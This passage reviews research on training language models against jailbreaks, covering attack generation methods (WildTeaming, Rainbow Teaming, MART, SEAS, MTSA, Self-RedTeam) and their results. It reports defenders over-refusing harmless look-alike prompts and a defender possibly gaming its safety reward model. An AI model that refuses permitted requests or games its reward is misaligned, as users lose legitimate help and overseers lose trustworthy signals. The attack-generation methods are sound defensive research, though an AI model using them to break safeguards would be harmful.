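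Developers can also use the model's own answers as training targets. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) removed the disguise from each attack, gave the model the plain request and recorded its answer. They then trained the model to give that answer to the disguised version. They kept only requests that the model refused when plain and answered when disguised, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model. After one pass through the data, the success rate of jailbreaks against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. The test jailbreaks were built from ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests, and included both attack types from training and new ones. The model also refused many more harmless requests, partly because the training data contained no benign look-alikes.

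Gupta and colleagues generate the target by giving the attack prompt to the defender itself. They sample 64 answers to each attack and pick one at random from those their judges classify as harmless. This fails if the defender never gives a harmless answer, but that happened for only 5 of 5,000 prompts with Llama 3 8B. The method also needs a filter that catches bad targets. *ThinkSafe* (2026) samples one answer per prompt and discards those that Llama Guard 3 classifies as unsafe. On harmful prompts, it discarded 0.16% of the answers from the largest Qwen3 model in the study, but 12.86% of those from a small distilled version of DeepSeek-R1.

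Fresh answers from the defender match its current policy and abilities, whereas training on an old dataset may teach it outdated rules or a weaker model's style. The evidence that this matters for jailbreaks is mixed. Irpan and colleagues also trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from its predecessor, and that version was better at answering one set of harmless look-alike prompts. But models trained on older answers consistently scored lower on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

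### One attack in three training formats

The phishing attack can enter training in three forms. Call the role-play prompt $x$, the wanted answer $y^+$ and the phishing email $y^-$.

| Format | What developers store | What training does |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised example | $x$ and $y^+$ | Makes $y^+$ more probable |
| Preference pair | $x$, $y^+$ and $y^-$ | Makes $y^+$ more probable relative to $y^-$ |
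| Reinforcement learning prompt | $x$ and a scoring rule | Scores new answers and reinforces the better ones |

The search has already produced $y^-$, so a preference pair costs little more than a supervised example. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to train on such pairs, minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

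where $p_0$ gives the probabilities before training, $p_\theta$ gives them during training, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the wanted answer gains on the harmful one. Irpan and colleagues took $y^+$ from the plain request and $y^-$ from the disguised one. DPO often reduced jailbreaks by as much as supervised training or more, but it made the models less willing to answer harmless requests.

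Another method tested needs no target answer. It trains the model so that its internal activations on the disguised request match those on the plain request. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks still succeeded 38.1% of the time on average, compared with 5.7% after supervised training. But the model answered 88.3% of harmless look-alikes, compared with 75.5% after supervised training.

A reinforcement learning prompt comes with no fixed answer, so the defender learns from the scores its own answers receive. Yuan and colleagues use the reward $r=h\cdot s$, where $h$ measures helpfulness and $s$ measures safety, both from 0 to 1. A complete phishing email has $s=0$, so its reward is 0. A flat refusal might have $s=1$ and $h=0.1$, for a reward of 0.1, while a refusal with advice on spotting phishing might have $s=1$ and $h=0.6$, for a reward of 0.6. The judge now scores answers throughout training,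 so its errors can shape the defender's behaviour. If it scored harmful answers as safe when they opened with an apology, the defender could get a high reward by apologising and then complying.

### Harmless look-alikes as training data

A harmful request contains a lot of harmless language. The phishing prompt includes a role play, a polite request for help and the ordinary task of writing an email. If every training prompt with these features ends in a refusal, the model may learn to refuse any prompt that has them. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call such features refusal triggers in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request and keep the rest. A chat model refused 3.6% of these harmless versions before the safety training, and all of them after training on harmful requests alone. When the training loss gave harmless data 80% of the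 weight, the model still refused 71% of them.

Harmless training data reduces refusals of harmless prompts more when it resembles the harmful data. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general instructions with 248 examples based on the harmless versions. The model refused 96% of a set of school maths problems after training with the general instructions, but only 1% after training with the matched examples. Refusals on a harder set of harmless prompts fell from almost 100% to 59%. However, the attack success rate on three test sets rose from at most 1.4% to between 2.1% and 8.0%. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, which can misclassify answers, but the difference on the maths problems is too large for misclassification to explain.

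Gupta and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on attacks that sometimes succeeded against it, with and without an equal number of harmless prompts written like jailbreaks. Both sets of runs used the same attacks in the same order.

| Training data | Attack success rate | Refusal of look-alikes | Refusal of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Plain harmless prompts | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
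| Hardest attacks | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Hardest attacks and look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random attacks and look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

The success rate here is the share of test attacks that drew a harmful answer. Adding look-alikes to the training data removed more than half of the added refusals on plain prompts, but the model trained on the hardest attacks still refused about half of the look-alikes. A smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, showed the same pattern but over-refused more. When trained on the hardest attacks, it refused 90% of look-alikes without look-alikes in its training data and 66% with them.

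### WildTeaming and WildJailbreak

The largest test of these ideas among the studies here uses tactics that real users invented. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), by a team at the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and two other universities, describes a method, WildTeaming, and a dataset, WildJailbreak.

The method begins by mining tactics from two public collections of chatbot conversations. The team took prompts from single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation system had flagged and gave them to a model with light safety training. They kept the roughly 16,850 prompts that drew harmful answers, read about 200 of these, and defined 35 tactics. For each prompt in the full set, GPT-4 then extracted the underlying request and listed the tactics in use, including new ones, with a definition of each. This produced 105,438 mentions of tactics. Because very different names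 often described the same tactic, the team grouped the mentions by the similarity of their definitions, into 5,688 distinct clusters.

In the second stage, a program picks several tactics at random and has a language model use them to rewrite a plain harmful request. Two classifiers discard rewrites that have drifted off topic or lost their harmful intent. WildTeaming was about as successful at finding one working attack per request as PAIR, an established program in which a language model repeatedly revises its attack, and it was better at finding several different ones. The team measured how often each method found one, two, three, four or five distinct successes in thirty tries and averaged the five rates. Against GPT-4, WildTeaming scored 60.1% and PAIR 44.9%.

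WildJailbreak contains about 262,000 prompts with answers, in four kinds:

- Plain harmful requests (50,050). GPT-4 wrote these across 13 categories of risk, and GPT-3.5 wrote refusals, with instructions to explain the problem and suggest alternatives.
- Plain benign requests (50,050). These mention sensitive topics or use words that sound dangerous, such as a question about killing pests. GPT-3.5 answered them.
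- Adversarial harmful requests (82,728). WildTeaming rewrote the plain harmful requests using two to seven tactics each. The team reused the refusals from the plain versions.
- Adversarial benign requests (78,706). WildTeaming rewrote the plain benign requests in the same style, and GPT-3.5 answered them.

The team skipped the usual check that each attack succeeded against the model they were about to train. They relied on a classifier to decide whether each rewritten prompt was still harmful, and it agreed with human labels on 81% of adversarial prompts. Some harmless prompts are therefore probably paired with refusals, and some harmful ones may be paired with helpful answers.

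The team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on about 300,000 general instructions plus different parts of WildJailbreak to measure what each kind of data contributes. The full mixture contained 50,000 examples of each kind. The first three result columns in the table show the share of prompts that drew a harmful answer. "Older templates" are jailbreaks from a separate collection of human-written prompts.

| Safety data | Plain requests | WildJailbreak attacks | Older templates | Refusal of adversarial benign prompts |
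|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 66.0% | 0.8% |
| Plain harmful | 5.0% | 58.2% | 49.3% | 2.0% |
| Plain harmful and benign | 1.9% | 57.5% | 43.7% | 1.2% |
| Adversarial harmful | 32.1% | 1.0% | 44.3% | 54.8% |
| Adversarial harmful and benign | 20.8% | 2.5% | 16.0% | 2.8% |
| All harmful | 5.7% | 0.2% | 36.7% | 54.4% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 14.0% | 1.6% |

Training on plain harmful requests did little against jailbreaks. Training only on disguised harmful requests left the model answering about a third of plain ones, so neither kind can replace the other. Training on harmless requests that look like jailbreaks almost eliminated over-refusal on prompts of that type. Plain harmless requests had a smaller effect. Adding them to plain harmful requests lowered refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, from 10.4% to 6.4%.

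Adding benign data to the adversarial harmful data also cut the older templates' success rate from 44.3% to 16.0%. Perhaps the contrast between the two kinds of data taught the model to respond to the underlying request rather than the prompt's style, although the experiment did not test this explanation.

The 14% success rate on older templates is a better guide to how the model handles attacks from elsewhere than the 1.7% on WildJailbreak's own attacks. WildJailbreak's test requests were new, but its training and test attacks both used tactics from the same 500 most common clusters. The safety data did little harm to general ability. The score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, rose from 5.84 to 6.29 out of 10, while the win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 75.9% to 74.6%.

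### How much data, and in what mixture

Training mixtures have no standard share of safety data. The share is about 40% in the full WildJailbreak mixture, 20% in *Alignment-Weighted DPO* and 10% in *FalseReject* (2025), which trains models on harmless requests that they tend to refuse. *FalseReject* took its ratio from earlier work instead of testing alternatives.

Studies seem to disagree on how many examples are needed. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, 2,000 safety examples made a model much safer, but it took up to 60,000 to raise its score for handling harmful and harmless prompts correctly above 95%. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026), which studied models that send each token through only some of their parts, found that training on 25% to 50% of the successful jailbreaks generally worked about as well as training on all of them. Wang and colleagues used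 only 1,000 examples. GPT-4o scored their 40,961 requests and answers on safety, use of the right policy and soundness of reasoning, and only 2,368 received full marks on all three. Two models trained on the final 1,000 gave safe answers 92% of the time on average, compared with 71% after training on SafeChain, an earlier set of 40,000 examples.

That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of quantity, because the two datasets also differ in how the answers reason about safety. Comparisons within each dataset are more useful. Training on a random 1,000 examples from SafeChain gave 67% safe answers, and using forty times as many added only about four points. In Wang and colleagues' collection, choosing high-scoring examples instead of middling ones added 12 points. More examples seem to help mainly when they add something new, as WildJailbreak's varied tactics may have done.

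Additional safety data can make models less safe. *DataRx* (2026) mixed safety examples into training on maths problems. With one noisy dataset, safety fell as the share of safety examples grew. With a cleaner one, a few examples sharply reduced attack success, but adding more sometimes raised it again, possibly because the examples covered too narrow a range of risks. More safety data also generally increased over-refusal. When Wang and colleagues added 915 benign variants of their harmful requests, correct responses to borderline harmless questions rose from 68.9% to 78.1%, but the share of safe answers on harmful prompts fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

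The difficulty of the attacks matters too. Gupta and colleagues ranked attacks by how many of the 64 sampled answers were harmful, then trained on either the hardest half, which drew the most harmful answers, or a random half. When they also mixed in look-alikes, the hardest half gave better protection, but the random half led to fewer refusals of look-alikes. Many of the easier attacks may not be real attacks. In the easier half for Llama 3 8B, 39% of the prompts had just one flagged answer out of 64. The three-judge panel in the earlier calculation would wrongly flag 0.7% of harmless answers. At that rate, 37% of prompts that never caused a real failure would still be flagged at least once.

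## Training on one batch of attacks, then in rounds

### A single round of fine-tuning

The simplest way to use a set of attacks is to fine-tune the defender on them once. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues did this in *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) with Llama 2-chat 7B, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. They first collected attacks in a grid, which they call an archive. One side lists ten risk categories, such as criminal planning and self-harm, and the other lists ten attack styles, such as role play and misspellings. Each of the 100 cells holds the most effective attack found so far for that combination of risk and style.

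The search fills and improves the archive by repeating three steps:

1. Pick an attack from the archive at random and choose a different cell for its descendant, favouring cells where the current attack is weak.
2. Have a language model rewrite the attack to fit the new cell's risk category, then its style. Discard the result if it is too similar to the original.
3. Give the new attack to the defender. A judge compares the answer with the one drawn by the attack already in the cell, and the attack with the more harmful answer takes the place.

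GPT-4 judged 92% of the attacks in an archive successful after 2,000 repetitions. Without the similarity check, the rate rose to 99%, but the search reused the same effective prompts in many cells, and the average self-BLEU score, which measures overlapping text, rose from 0.42 to 0.79.

Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search 15 times and got 1,500 attacks. They fine-tuned the model on the 1,200 attacks from 12 of the runs, paired with refusals written by a larger Llama 2 model, and kept the other 300 for testing. The success rate of the test attacks fell from 92% to 0.3%. PAIR, an attack program not used in the training, succeeded on 14% of a separate set of harmful requests before the fine-tuning and on none afterwards. Scores on tests of general knowledge and school maths fell by less than one percentage point.

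The 300 test attacks came from the same search over the same 100 cells, so they were mostly new examples of familiar attacks. The team then ran the search again against the fine-tuned model, and 39% of the attacks in the new archive succeeded. Training had made the model much harder to attack, but the test on the 300 attacks greatly overstated the improvement.

### Multiplying a few observed attacks

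Developers may also learn of a jailbreak because someone is already using it, and then they have only a few examples to train on. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could turn those few examples into a training set. The model summarises the tactic in an observed attack and writes a new attack that applies it to a different harmful request. They generated 1,000 variants for each of six tactics.

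Their best method trained a separate input filter instead of retraining the chat model. The filter reads each prompt and can block it before the chat model answers. They fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 with a LoRA adapter on the attacks and an equal number of ordinary user prompts, then adjusted the filter's threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training data unchanged.

With one observed example of each tactic, the filter reduced the attack success rate by 99.6% on variants like those observed and by 93.6% on unseen variants, averaged over three chat models. An unseen variant might use Morse code where the observed attack used another cipher, or add more examples to a long prompt. The experiment did not test the filter on any tactic for which it had no example.

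When Peng and colleagues trained the filter only on repeated copies of the observed attacks, attacks had an average success rate of 12% across both kinds of test. Training on 1,000 generated variants per tactic lowered the rate to about 1.3%, even though many of the variants failed to preserve the original tactic or request. Filters made of text-matching rules also worked well on familiar variants but lost much more of their effect on unseen ones.

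Developers can update a separate filter without changing how the chat model answers the prompts that get through. But this works only if they notice the attack, and the update comes too late when a single harmful answer can do serious damage. Peng and colleagues add that an attacker who knows how the filter is updated may be able to design attacks around it, though they did not test this.

### Why a patched model needs a new search

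The most effective attacks depend on a model's weights, so they can change after fine-tuning. *Rainbow Teaming*'s second search succeeded in 39% of cells. The first searches may have missed some weaknesses, especially since each archive kept only one attack per cell, or the training may have created new ones. Developers can distinguish these by trying the new attacks on the original model. If an attack works only on the fine-tuned model, the training introduced the weakness.

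*Safin-1.5* (2026) describes collecting a new set of attacks for every version of the model, partly to catch weaknesses that earlier updates introduced.

The attacker may also have to change. *MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) tried several sources of attacks over repeated rounds of training. Noise-like suffixes from GCG drew the most harmful answers in the first round, but became much less effective once the defender had trained on them. They were ungrammatical and always came at the end of the prompt, which probably made them easy to recognise. Training on them also gave only modest protection against attacks in ordinary prose.

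### Choosing data for both models in each round

MART, short for multi-round automatic red-teaming, updates the attacker as well as the defender. Ge and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, an early open model, on about 3,900 general instructions and started both models from the result. They also assembled about 2,400 attack prompts by hand and used 1,700 of them for training. The attacker learned from these to turn one attack into another with the same topic and style.

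Each round has five steps.

1. Write new attacks. The attacker receives prompts that succeeded in the previous round and writes similar ones.
2. Collect answers. The defender answers every new prompt.
3. Score the answers. One reward model gives each answer a safety score $s$ and another gives it a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1.
4. Select the data. The scores decide which model learns from the prompt $p$ and its answer $a$:

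$$
(p,a)\;\longrightarrow\;
\begin{cases}
\text{attacker's training data} & \text{if } s<\theta_{\text{attack}}\\
\text{defender's training data} & \text{if } s>\theta_{\text{safe}}\ \text{and}\ h>\theta_{\text{help}}\\
\text{neither} & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

5. Update both models. The attacker learns to produce the successful prompt when it sees the earlier prompt that inspired it. The defender learns to give the selected answer.

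Here $\theta_{\text{attack}}$, $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ and $\theta_{\text{help}}$ are fixed thresholds. The best values for the defender's data were 0.8 for safety and 0.4 for helpfulness. In one published example, a blunt refusal to write an insulting message scored 0.91 for safety but 0.27 for helpfulness, so it was left out of the training data. In another, a user asked how people might avoid paying taxes. The defender's answer warned that this was illegal and suggested legal ways to save money. It scored 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness, so it was added to the training data.

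Under this rule, the defender trains only on prompts that it has already answered well. An attack that succeeds every time helps to train the attacker, but the defender never trains on a better answer to it. Ge and colleagues partly made up for this in two rounds. In the first round, they added a safety instruction to the prompts, which drew safer answers, and trained the defender on the best of those. In the last round, they sampled several answers to each prompt to improve the chance of finding a good one.

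The table shows the share of prompts whose answers the safety reward model scored as unsafe. The first two rows use fixed test sets, and the third uses the attacks generated in each round.

| Test prompts | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MART's own test set | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Anthropic's human-written attacks | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
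| New attacks from the attacker | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

On MART's own test set, the reward model flagged about 85% fewer answers as unsafe after training. Human reviewers found a smaller drop on the same prompts, from 17.2% to 8.0%. Before training, the reward model flagged many more answers than the reviewers did, but afterwards it flagged fewer than they did. The same reward model had selected the defender's training data, so the defender may have learned to write answers that the reward model scored as safe even when people disagreed.

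The defender became only slightly less helpful. Between the first and fourth rounds, scores on the team's own set of harmless prompts fell by 3–4%, and scores on AlpacaEval barely changed. The defender's training used no additional helpfulness data.

### Training on pairs of successes and failures

MART's defender could learn from its good answers but not directly from its bad ones. *SEAS* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2024) used both kinds. In each round, its attacker wrote five attacks for each of 5,000 starting prompts, and the defender answered every attack five times, giving 125,000 answers. Llama Guard 2 then classified each answer as safe or unsafe.

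These repeated samples provide preference pairs for both models. When the same attack draws both a safe and a harmful answer, the defender is trained to prefer the safe one. When the same starting prompt leads to both a successful and a failed attack, the attacker is trained to prefer the successful one. Both are trained with direct preference optimisation, with the previous round's model as the reference. Each round supplied about 4,800 pairs for the attacker and 2,000 for the defender. To preserve the defender's general abilities, Diao and colleagues added 7,000 pairs of ordinary data in the first round and 14,000 in each of the next two.

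The defender started as a version of Llama 3 8B with no special safety training. On a fixed set of 2,000 attacks, the success rate fell from 62% to 21% after one round, 11% after two and 7% after three. Supervised fine-tuning on the same data gave success rates of 68% after one round and 33% after two, so the pairs made a large difference. Over the rounds, the defender also refused fewer harmless prompts written in the style of attacks.

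Diao and colleagues then tested every attacker against every defender. Number 0 is the version before the first round.

| | Defender 0 | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker 0 | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| Attacker 1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| Attacker 2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
| Attacker 3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

Each defender became much better at resisting the earlier attackers. Attacker 0's success rate fell from 55% to 3% over the three rounds. But attacker 3 still succeeded in 74% of its attempts against defender 3, even though attacks in the fixed test set succeeded against that defender only 7% of the time. The fixed test set covered only a particular collection of attacks, and attacker 3 was using attacks outside it.

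The table also shows that most of attacker 3's successes against defender 3 must have used weaknesses that the third round of training left in place, not ones it created. Attacker 3 succeeded in 93% of its attempts against defender 2, the model from before that round, so at most 7% of its attempts could have failed against defender 2 but worked against defender 3.

The outcome was different when Diao and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-3B as both attacker and defender. The final attacker succeeded in only 1.1% of attempts against the final defender. However, the Qwen attacker was weaker to begin with, succeeding in 57% of attempts against the original defender, compared with 95% for the Llama attacker. The low final rate might mean that the defender had become safer, that the attacker had failed to keep up, or both.

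### Training on whole conversations

MART and SEAS both train on single prompts, which leaves out attacks that build up gradually. *MTSA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains for three rounds on conversations of up to five turns. Its attacker reasons about the conversation so far before writing each message, so it can change tactics in response to the defender's answers.

A defender's early answer may look harmless but make a later harmful answer more likely. MTSA addresses this by comparing two possible answers at the same point in a conversation. It continues the conversation separately from each one and scores both endings for safety and helpfulness. The defender then trains on the loss

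$$
\left(
\frac{1}{\eta}\left[
\log\frac{p_{t+1}(r\mid c)}{p_t(r\mid c)}
-\log\frac{p_{t+1}(r'\mid c)}{p_t(r'\mid c)}
\right]
-\big[R-R'\big]
\right)^2
$$

where $c$ is the conversation so far, $r$ and $r'$ are the two answers, and $R$ and $R'$ are the scores of the endings they led to. The defender's answer probabilities are $p_t$ before the update and $p_{t+1}$ during it, and $\eta$ controls how strongly the scores affect them. Suppose $\eta=1$ and the endings score 0.9 and 0.2. The loss is then zero when the odds of the first answer relative to the second have increased by a factor of $e^{0.7}$, or about two. An answer can become less probable because of where it leads, even if nothing in the answer itself is harmful.

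The table gives attack success rates against Zephyr-7B. RedQueen and ActorAttack are multi-turn attack methods that did not supply the training conversations.

| Defender | MTSA's final attacker | RedQueen | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 74.5% | 57.5% | 43.5% |
| After round 1 | 42.5% | 31.0% | 24.5% |
| After round 2 | 30.5% | 24.5% | 17.0% |
| After round 3 | 23.5% | 19.5% | 12.5% |

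The first round produced more than 60% of the total reduction in every column. The results on RedQueen and ActorAttack are encouraging, but their tactics may not have been entirely new to the defender. The team chose its attacker's starting tactics by sorting existing multi-turn attacks into categories, and it cited both RedQueen and ActorAttack as existing work.

Guo, Li and colleagues also ran MART for three rounds on the same model. MTSA's final attacker succeeded 48.5% of the time against the MART defender, about twice its rate against the MTSA defender. That test favours MTSA because the attacks came from its own attacker. The gap was smaller on BeaverTails, a separate set of single-turn prompts, where the attack success rate was 24.5% before training, 15.5% after MART and 11.5% after MTSA.

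MTSA reports inconsistent results on over-refusal. In its main results, the rate of wrong refusals on XSTest fell from 28.3% to 23.1%, but its discussion describes an increase of 5.62%. General ability, as measured by MT-Bench, barely changed, scoring 6.76 before training and 6.78 after.

### Patching the defender to widen the search

Active Attacks, by Yun and colleagues, instead uses rounds mainly to make the attacker look for new weaknesses. It does this by patching the defender in each round, and it trains the final defender only after the search is over.

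The attacker trains for 5,000 steps. After every 1,000 steps, the defender trains on the attacks found so far, and the attacker returns to its original weights and loses its stored examples. A separate collection keeps the successful attacks from every round. At the end, a new attacker learns to imitate this collection and generates 1,024 prompts for training the defender.

Yun and colleagues compared this with a GFlowNet attacker that searched against a fixed defender. A GFlowNet is trained to produce attacks in proportion to their reward, which should give more variety than always pursuing the highest reward. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B, each on one method's attacks, and tested each copy on the other method's attacks.

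| Defender trained on | Attacks used for testing | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet attacks | Active Attacks | 31.28% |
| Active Attacks | GFlowNet attacks | 0.07% |

Active Attacks found many weaknesses that the fixed search missed, and missed almost none that the fixed search found. Yun and colleagues divide the two rates and report a gain of more than 400 times, but this does not mean that the defender became 400 times safer. The 31% figure also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 26 percentage points across three runs. The pattern was similar for all four defenders tested, with average success rates of 28% and 0.2%.

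The additional patches added 78 minutes, or 6%, to a search that took about 22.5 hours. The variety of attacks rose from round to round and levelled off after about five.

These results cover a narrow range of attacks. Prompts were at most 20 tokens long and the defender's answers at most 30, which leaves little room for elaborate role plays and none for long conversations. The published examples are mostly direct questions, and some seem harmless. One question, which the safety classifier labelled as specialised advice, asks about the usual treatment for tetanus. Training a defender to refuse such questions could cause over-refusal, which the study's six tests of general ability don't measure.

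### When to stop

Ge and colleagues stopped MART after four rounds because only about 10% of new attacks succeeded, which left too few examples for another round. They suggested adding different attack methods or human red-teamers at that point. The low success rate was a practical reason to stop using that attacker, but it doesn't show that other attackers would fail. The SEAS results suggest that little harm on a fixed test set doesn't show this either. Developers need to know how the defender performs against a newly trained attacker, and preferably against other search methods.

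The attacker's success rate can also rise while the answers it obtains become less useful. *CHASE* (2026) reports that the rate rose from 51% to 62% and then 76% over three rounds. Meanwhile, the attacker's average StrongREJECT score, which measures how much useful help the harmful answers give on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.47 to 0.24 and then 0.22. The defender's average score on five attack methods kept out of training fell from 0.272 after one round to 0.162 after two and 0.115 after three, so the third round helped less than half as much as the second.

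Newer systems include a rule for when to stop training. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacks the current model with three search methods, using harmful requests from WildJailbreak. It then runs small experiments with different combinations of attacks and training methods, and trains the most promising candidates in full. A candidate can replace the current model only if it is safer on validation data, still follows instructions well enough and does not refuse too many harmless requests. The safest candidate that passes becomes the target for the next round. If none passes, *ReSI* keeps the current model and stops. It also stops after a preset number of rounds.

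The limits on lost ability are measured against the original model, not the previous round's, so that small losses don't add up unnoticed. If each round could lower the previous model's score by 2%, ten rounds could lower the original score by about 18% without any round exceeding the limit.

Zheng and colleagues tested four models with X-Teaming, an adaptive multi-turn attack left out of training. Its average success rate fell from 86.0% to 31.5% after training, with rates for individual models between 17.0% and 43.4%. GPT-5.6-Luna, the most resistant of the leading models tested for comparison, had a rate of 56.7%. This is strong evidence that current methods can improve resistance to an attack not used in training, although nearly a third of the attacks still worked. The before-and-after comparison doesn't separate the effect of repeating the rounds from that of trying many training methods.

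### Whether to replay old attacks

Training on new attacks could make a model forget how to handle old ones. One remedy is replay, which means mixing examples from earlier rounds into the new training data. ReSI divides its training data among three sources:

$$
\lambda_{\text{current}}+\lambda_{\text{replay}}+\lambda_{\text{general}}=1
$$

The three numbers are the shares of new safety examples, older safety examples and general tasks. The first small experiments use only new safety examples, to make the attack sources and training methods easier to compare. The later, full-scale experiments can adjust the mixture.

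The evidence here doesn't show that replay is always necessary. In SEAS, each round used newly generated attacks, yet the original attacker became less successful every time. But each new attacker was developed from the previous one, so its attacks may have been similar enough to earlier ones that training on them preserved the defender's resistance to both. Replay could matter more when developers switch to a very different kind of attack, such as from role-play prompts to noise-like suffixes.

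*RvB* (2026) also reports that defences from later rounds worked better against attacks from all earlier rounds. But its defences were guardrails outside the model, so the result is only weak evidence about forgetting in a model's weights.

A cautious approach is to save every successful attack and test each new version of the model on the full collection. If an old attack family starts working again, developers can put examples from it back into training. Testing on saved attacks takes much less compute than searching for new ones, but it can only detect known weaknesses that have returned.

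### Whether to restart from the original model

MART, SEAS and MTSA start each round of training from the previous round's defender. Developers could instead return to the original model and train it once on the attacks from every round. This would avoid carrying forward any side effects of the intermediate training and keep the last round from having too much influence.

Diao and colleagues compared training in rounds with training once, using the same data and training settings. After three successive rounds, the model had an attack success rate of 7.0% on their test set, compared with 26.8% for the original model trained once on the combined data. The model trained in rounds also scored higher on MT-Bench, at 7.45 compared with 6.28.

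That result favours continuing from the latest model, but the comparison was not entirely even. Later defenders wrote some of the answers in the later rounds' preference pairs, which may have made those pairs less suitable for training the original model. Yun and colleagues avoid this problem by generating new refusals with the model they are about to train. They did not compare their pooled training with updating a defender round by round, so it is unclear which approach works better when the answers come from the model about to be trained.

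Developers can also reuse pooled attacks when they replace the underlying model and have to start training again. Yun and colleagues used 1,024 attacks found against the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to train nine other models with up to 70 billion parameters. The trained models resisted between 97.5% and 99.4% of the test attacks, but those attacks had also been developed against the small Qwen model. An old collection can give a new model a good start, but developers still have to search the new model for its own weaknesses.

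## Training attacker and defender together

In MART and SEAS, the attacker writes thousands of attacks before either model changes. Co-training instead updates both models in the same run, after much smaller batches of attacks, so the defender trains on attacks aimed at its current weaknesses and the attacker has to drop a tactic soon after it stops working. Reinforcement learning suits co-training because it needs no stored answers.

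### Why the rewards oppose each other

In the simplest version, the judge gives each exchange a score, which the defender tries to raise and the attacker tries to lower. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, write this as

$$\min_{\pi_A}\;\max_{\pi_D}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_A,\;y\sim\pi_D(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

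where $\pi_A$ is the attacker, $\pi_D$ the defender, $x$ an attack and $y$ the answer. The score $r$ is −1 for an unsafe answer and between 0 and 1 for a safe one, with 0 for a bare refusal. This is a zero-sum game, because one player gains exactly what the other loses.

Liu and colleagues prove that the defender answers every possible prompt safely at the game's Nash equilibrium, the point at which neither player can do better by changing only its own behaviour. If one prompt still drew an unsafe answer, an attacker could send it every time and hold the score at −1, so the equilibrium attacker must already be doing at least as well. But the defender could then raise the score to 0 by refusing everything, so the players would not be at equilibrium.

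The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will reach an equilibrium, and "safe" here means safe according to the judge. The theorem also allows a useless defender. If the attacker sends only requests for which no safe answer scores higher than a refusal, a defender that refuses everything can't raise its score by changing.

Training can easily produce a defender that refuses everything. Suppose the defender receives a reward of 1 for a safe answer and 0 for a harmful one. A flat refusal gets 1 every time, however well the attack hides its purpose. Working out which requests are harmful is harder, sometimes fails, and never gets a higher reward. Training encourages the defender to learn the difference only if it includes harmless requests and reduces the reward for refusing them.

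### One model in both roles

Liu and colleagues' system, Self-RedTeam, uses a single model as both attacker and defender. It draws on 26,000 plain requests from WildJailbreak, half of them harmful. The defender receives half of each kind unchanged. The attacker rewrites the rest, disguising the harmful requests and making the harmless ones look like jailbreaks. In each role, the model reasons before it writes, without seeing the other role's reasoning. A safety classifier, WildGuard, then labels whether the prompt was harmful, whether the answer was harmful and whether the answer was a refusal.

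The defender gains or loses reward based on whether its answer is safe, and separately on whether it was right to refuse or answer. The attacker gets the opposite reward. If each part is worth one point, the rewards are as follows.

| Prompt | Answer | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Safe answer without a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
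| Harmless | Safe, helpful answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a defender that refuses everything averages 1 point, while one that refuses only the harmful ones averages 2. The rewards still favour caution. If a prompt has probability $p$ of being harmful, refusing scores $2p$ on average and complying scores $2-4p$, so refusing scores higher whenever $p$ is above one third.

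The attacker could exploit its reward by turning a harmful request into a harmless one, or the reverse. Another reward therefore depends on whether the classifier gives the rewritten prompt the same label as the original.

The game rewards for attack and defence always add up to zero, so a single model playing both roles can't improve by raising their total. Training has to apply each role's reward only to the text the model wrote in that role. Liu and colleagues also normalise the two roles' advantages separately, which they found critical.

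To test whether it mattered that the attacker changed during training, they trained other defenders by reinforcement learning on a fixed set of attacks. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. The DAN ("Do Anything Now") prompts are older, human-written jailbreaks that tell a model to act as a character without rules. The last column is the win rate on AlpacaEval, the instruction-following test.

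| Training | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN prompts | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
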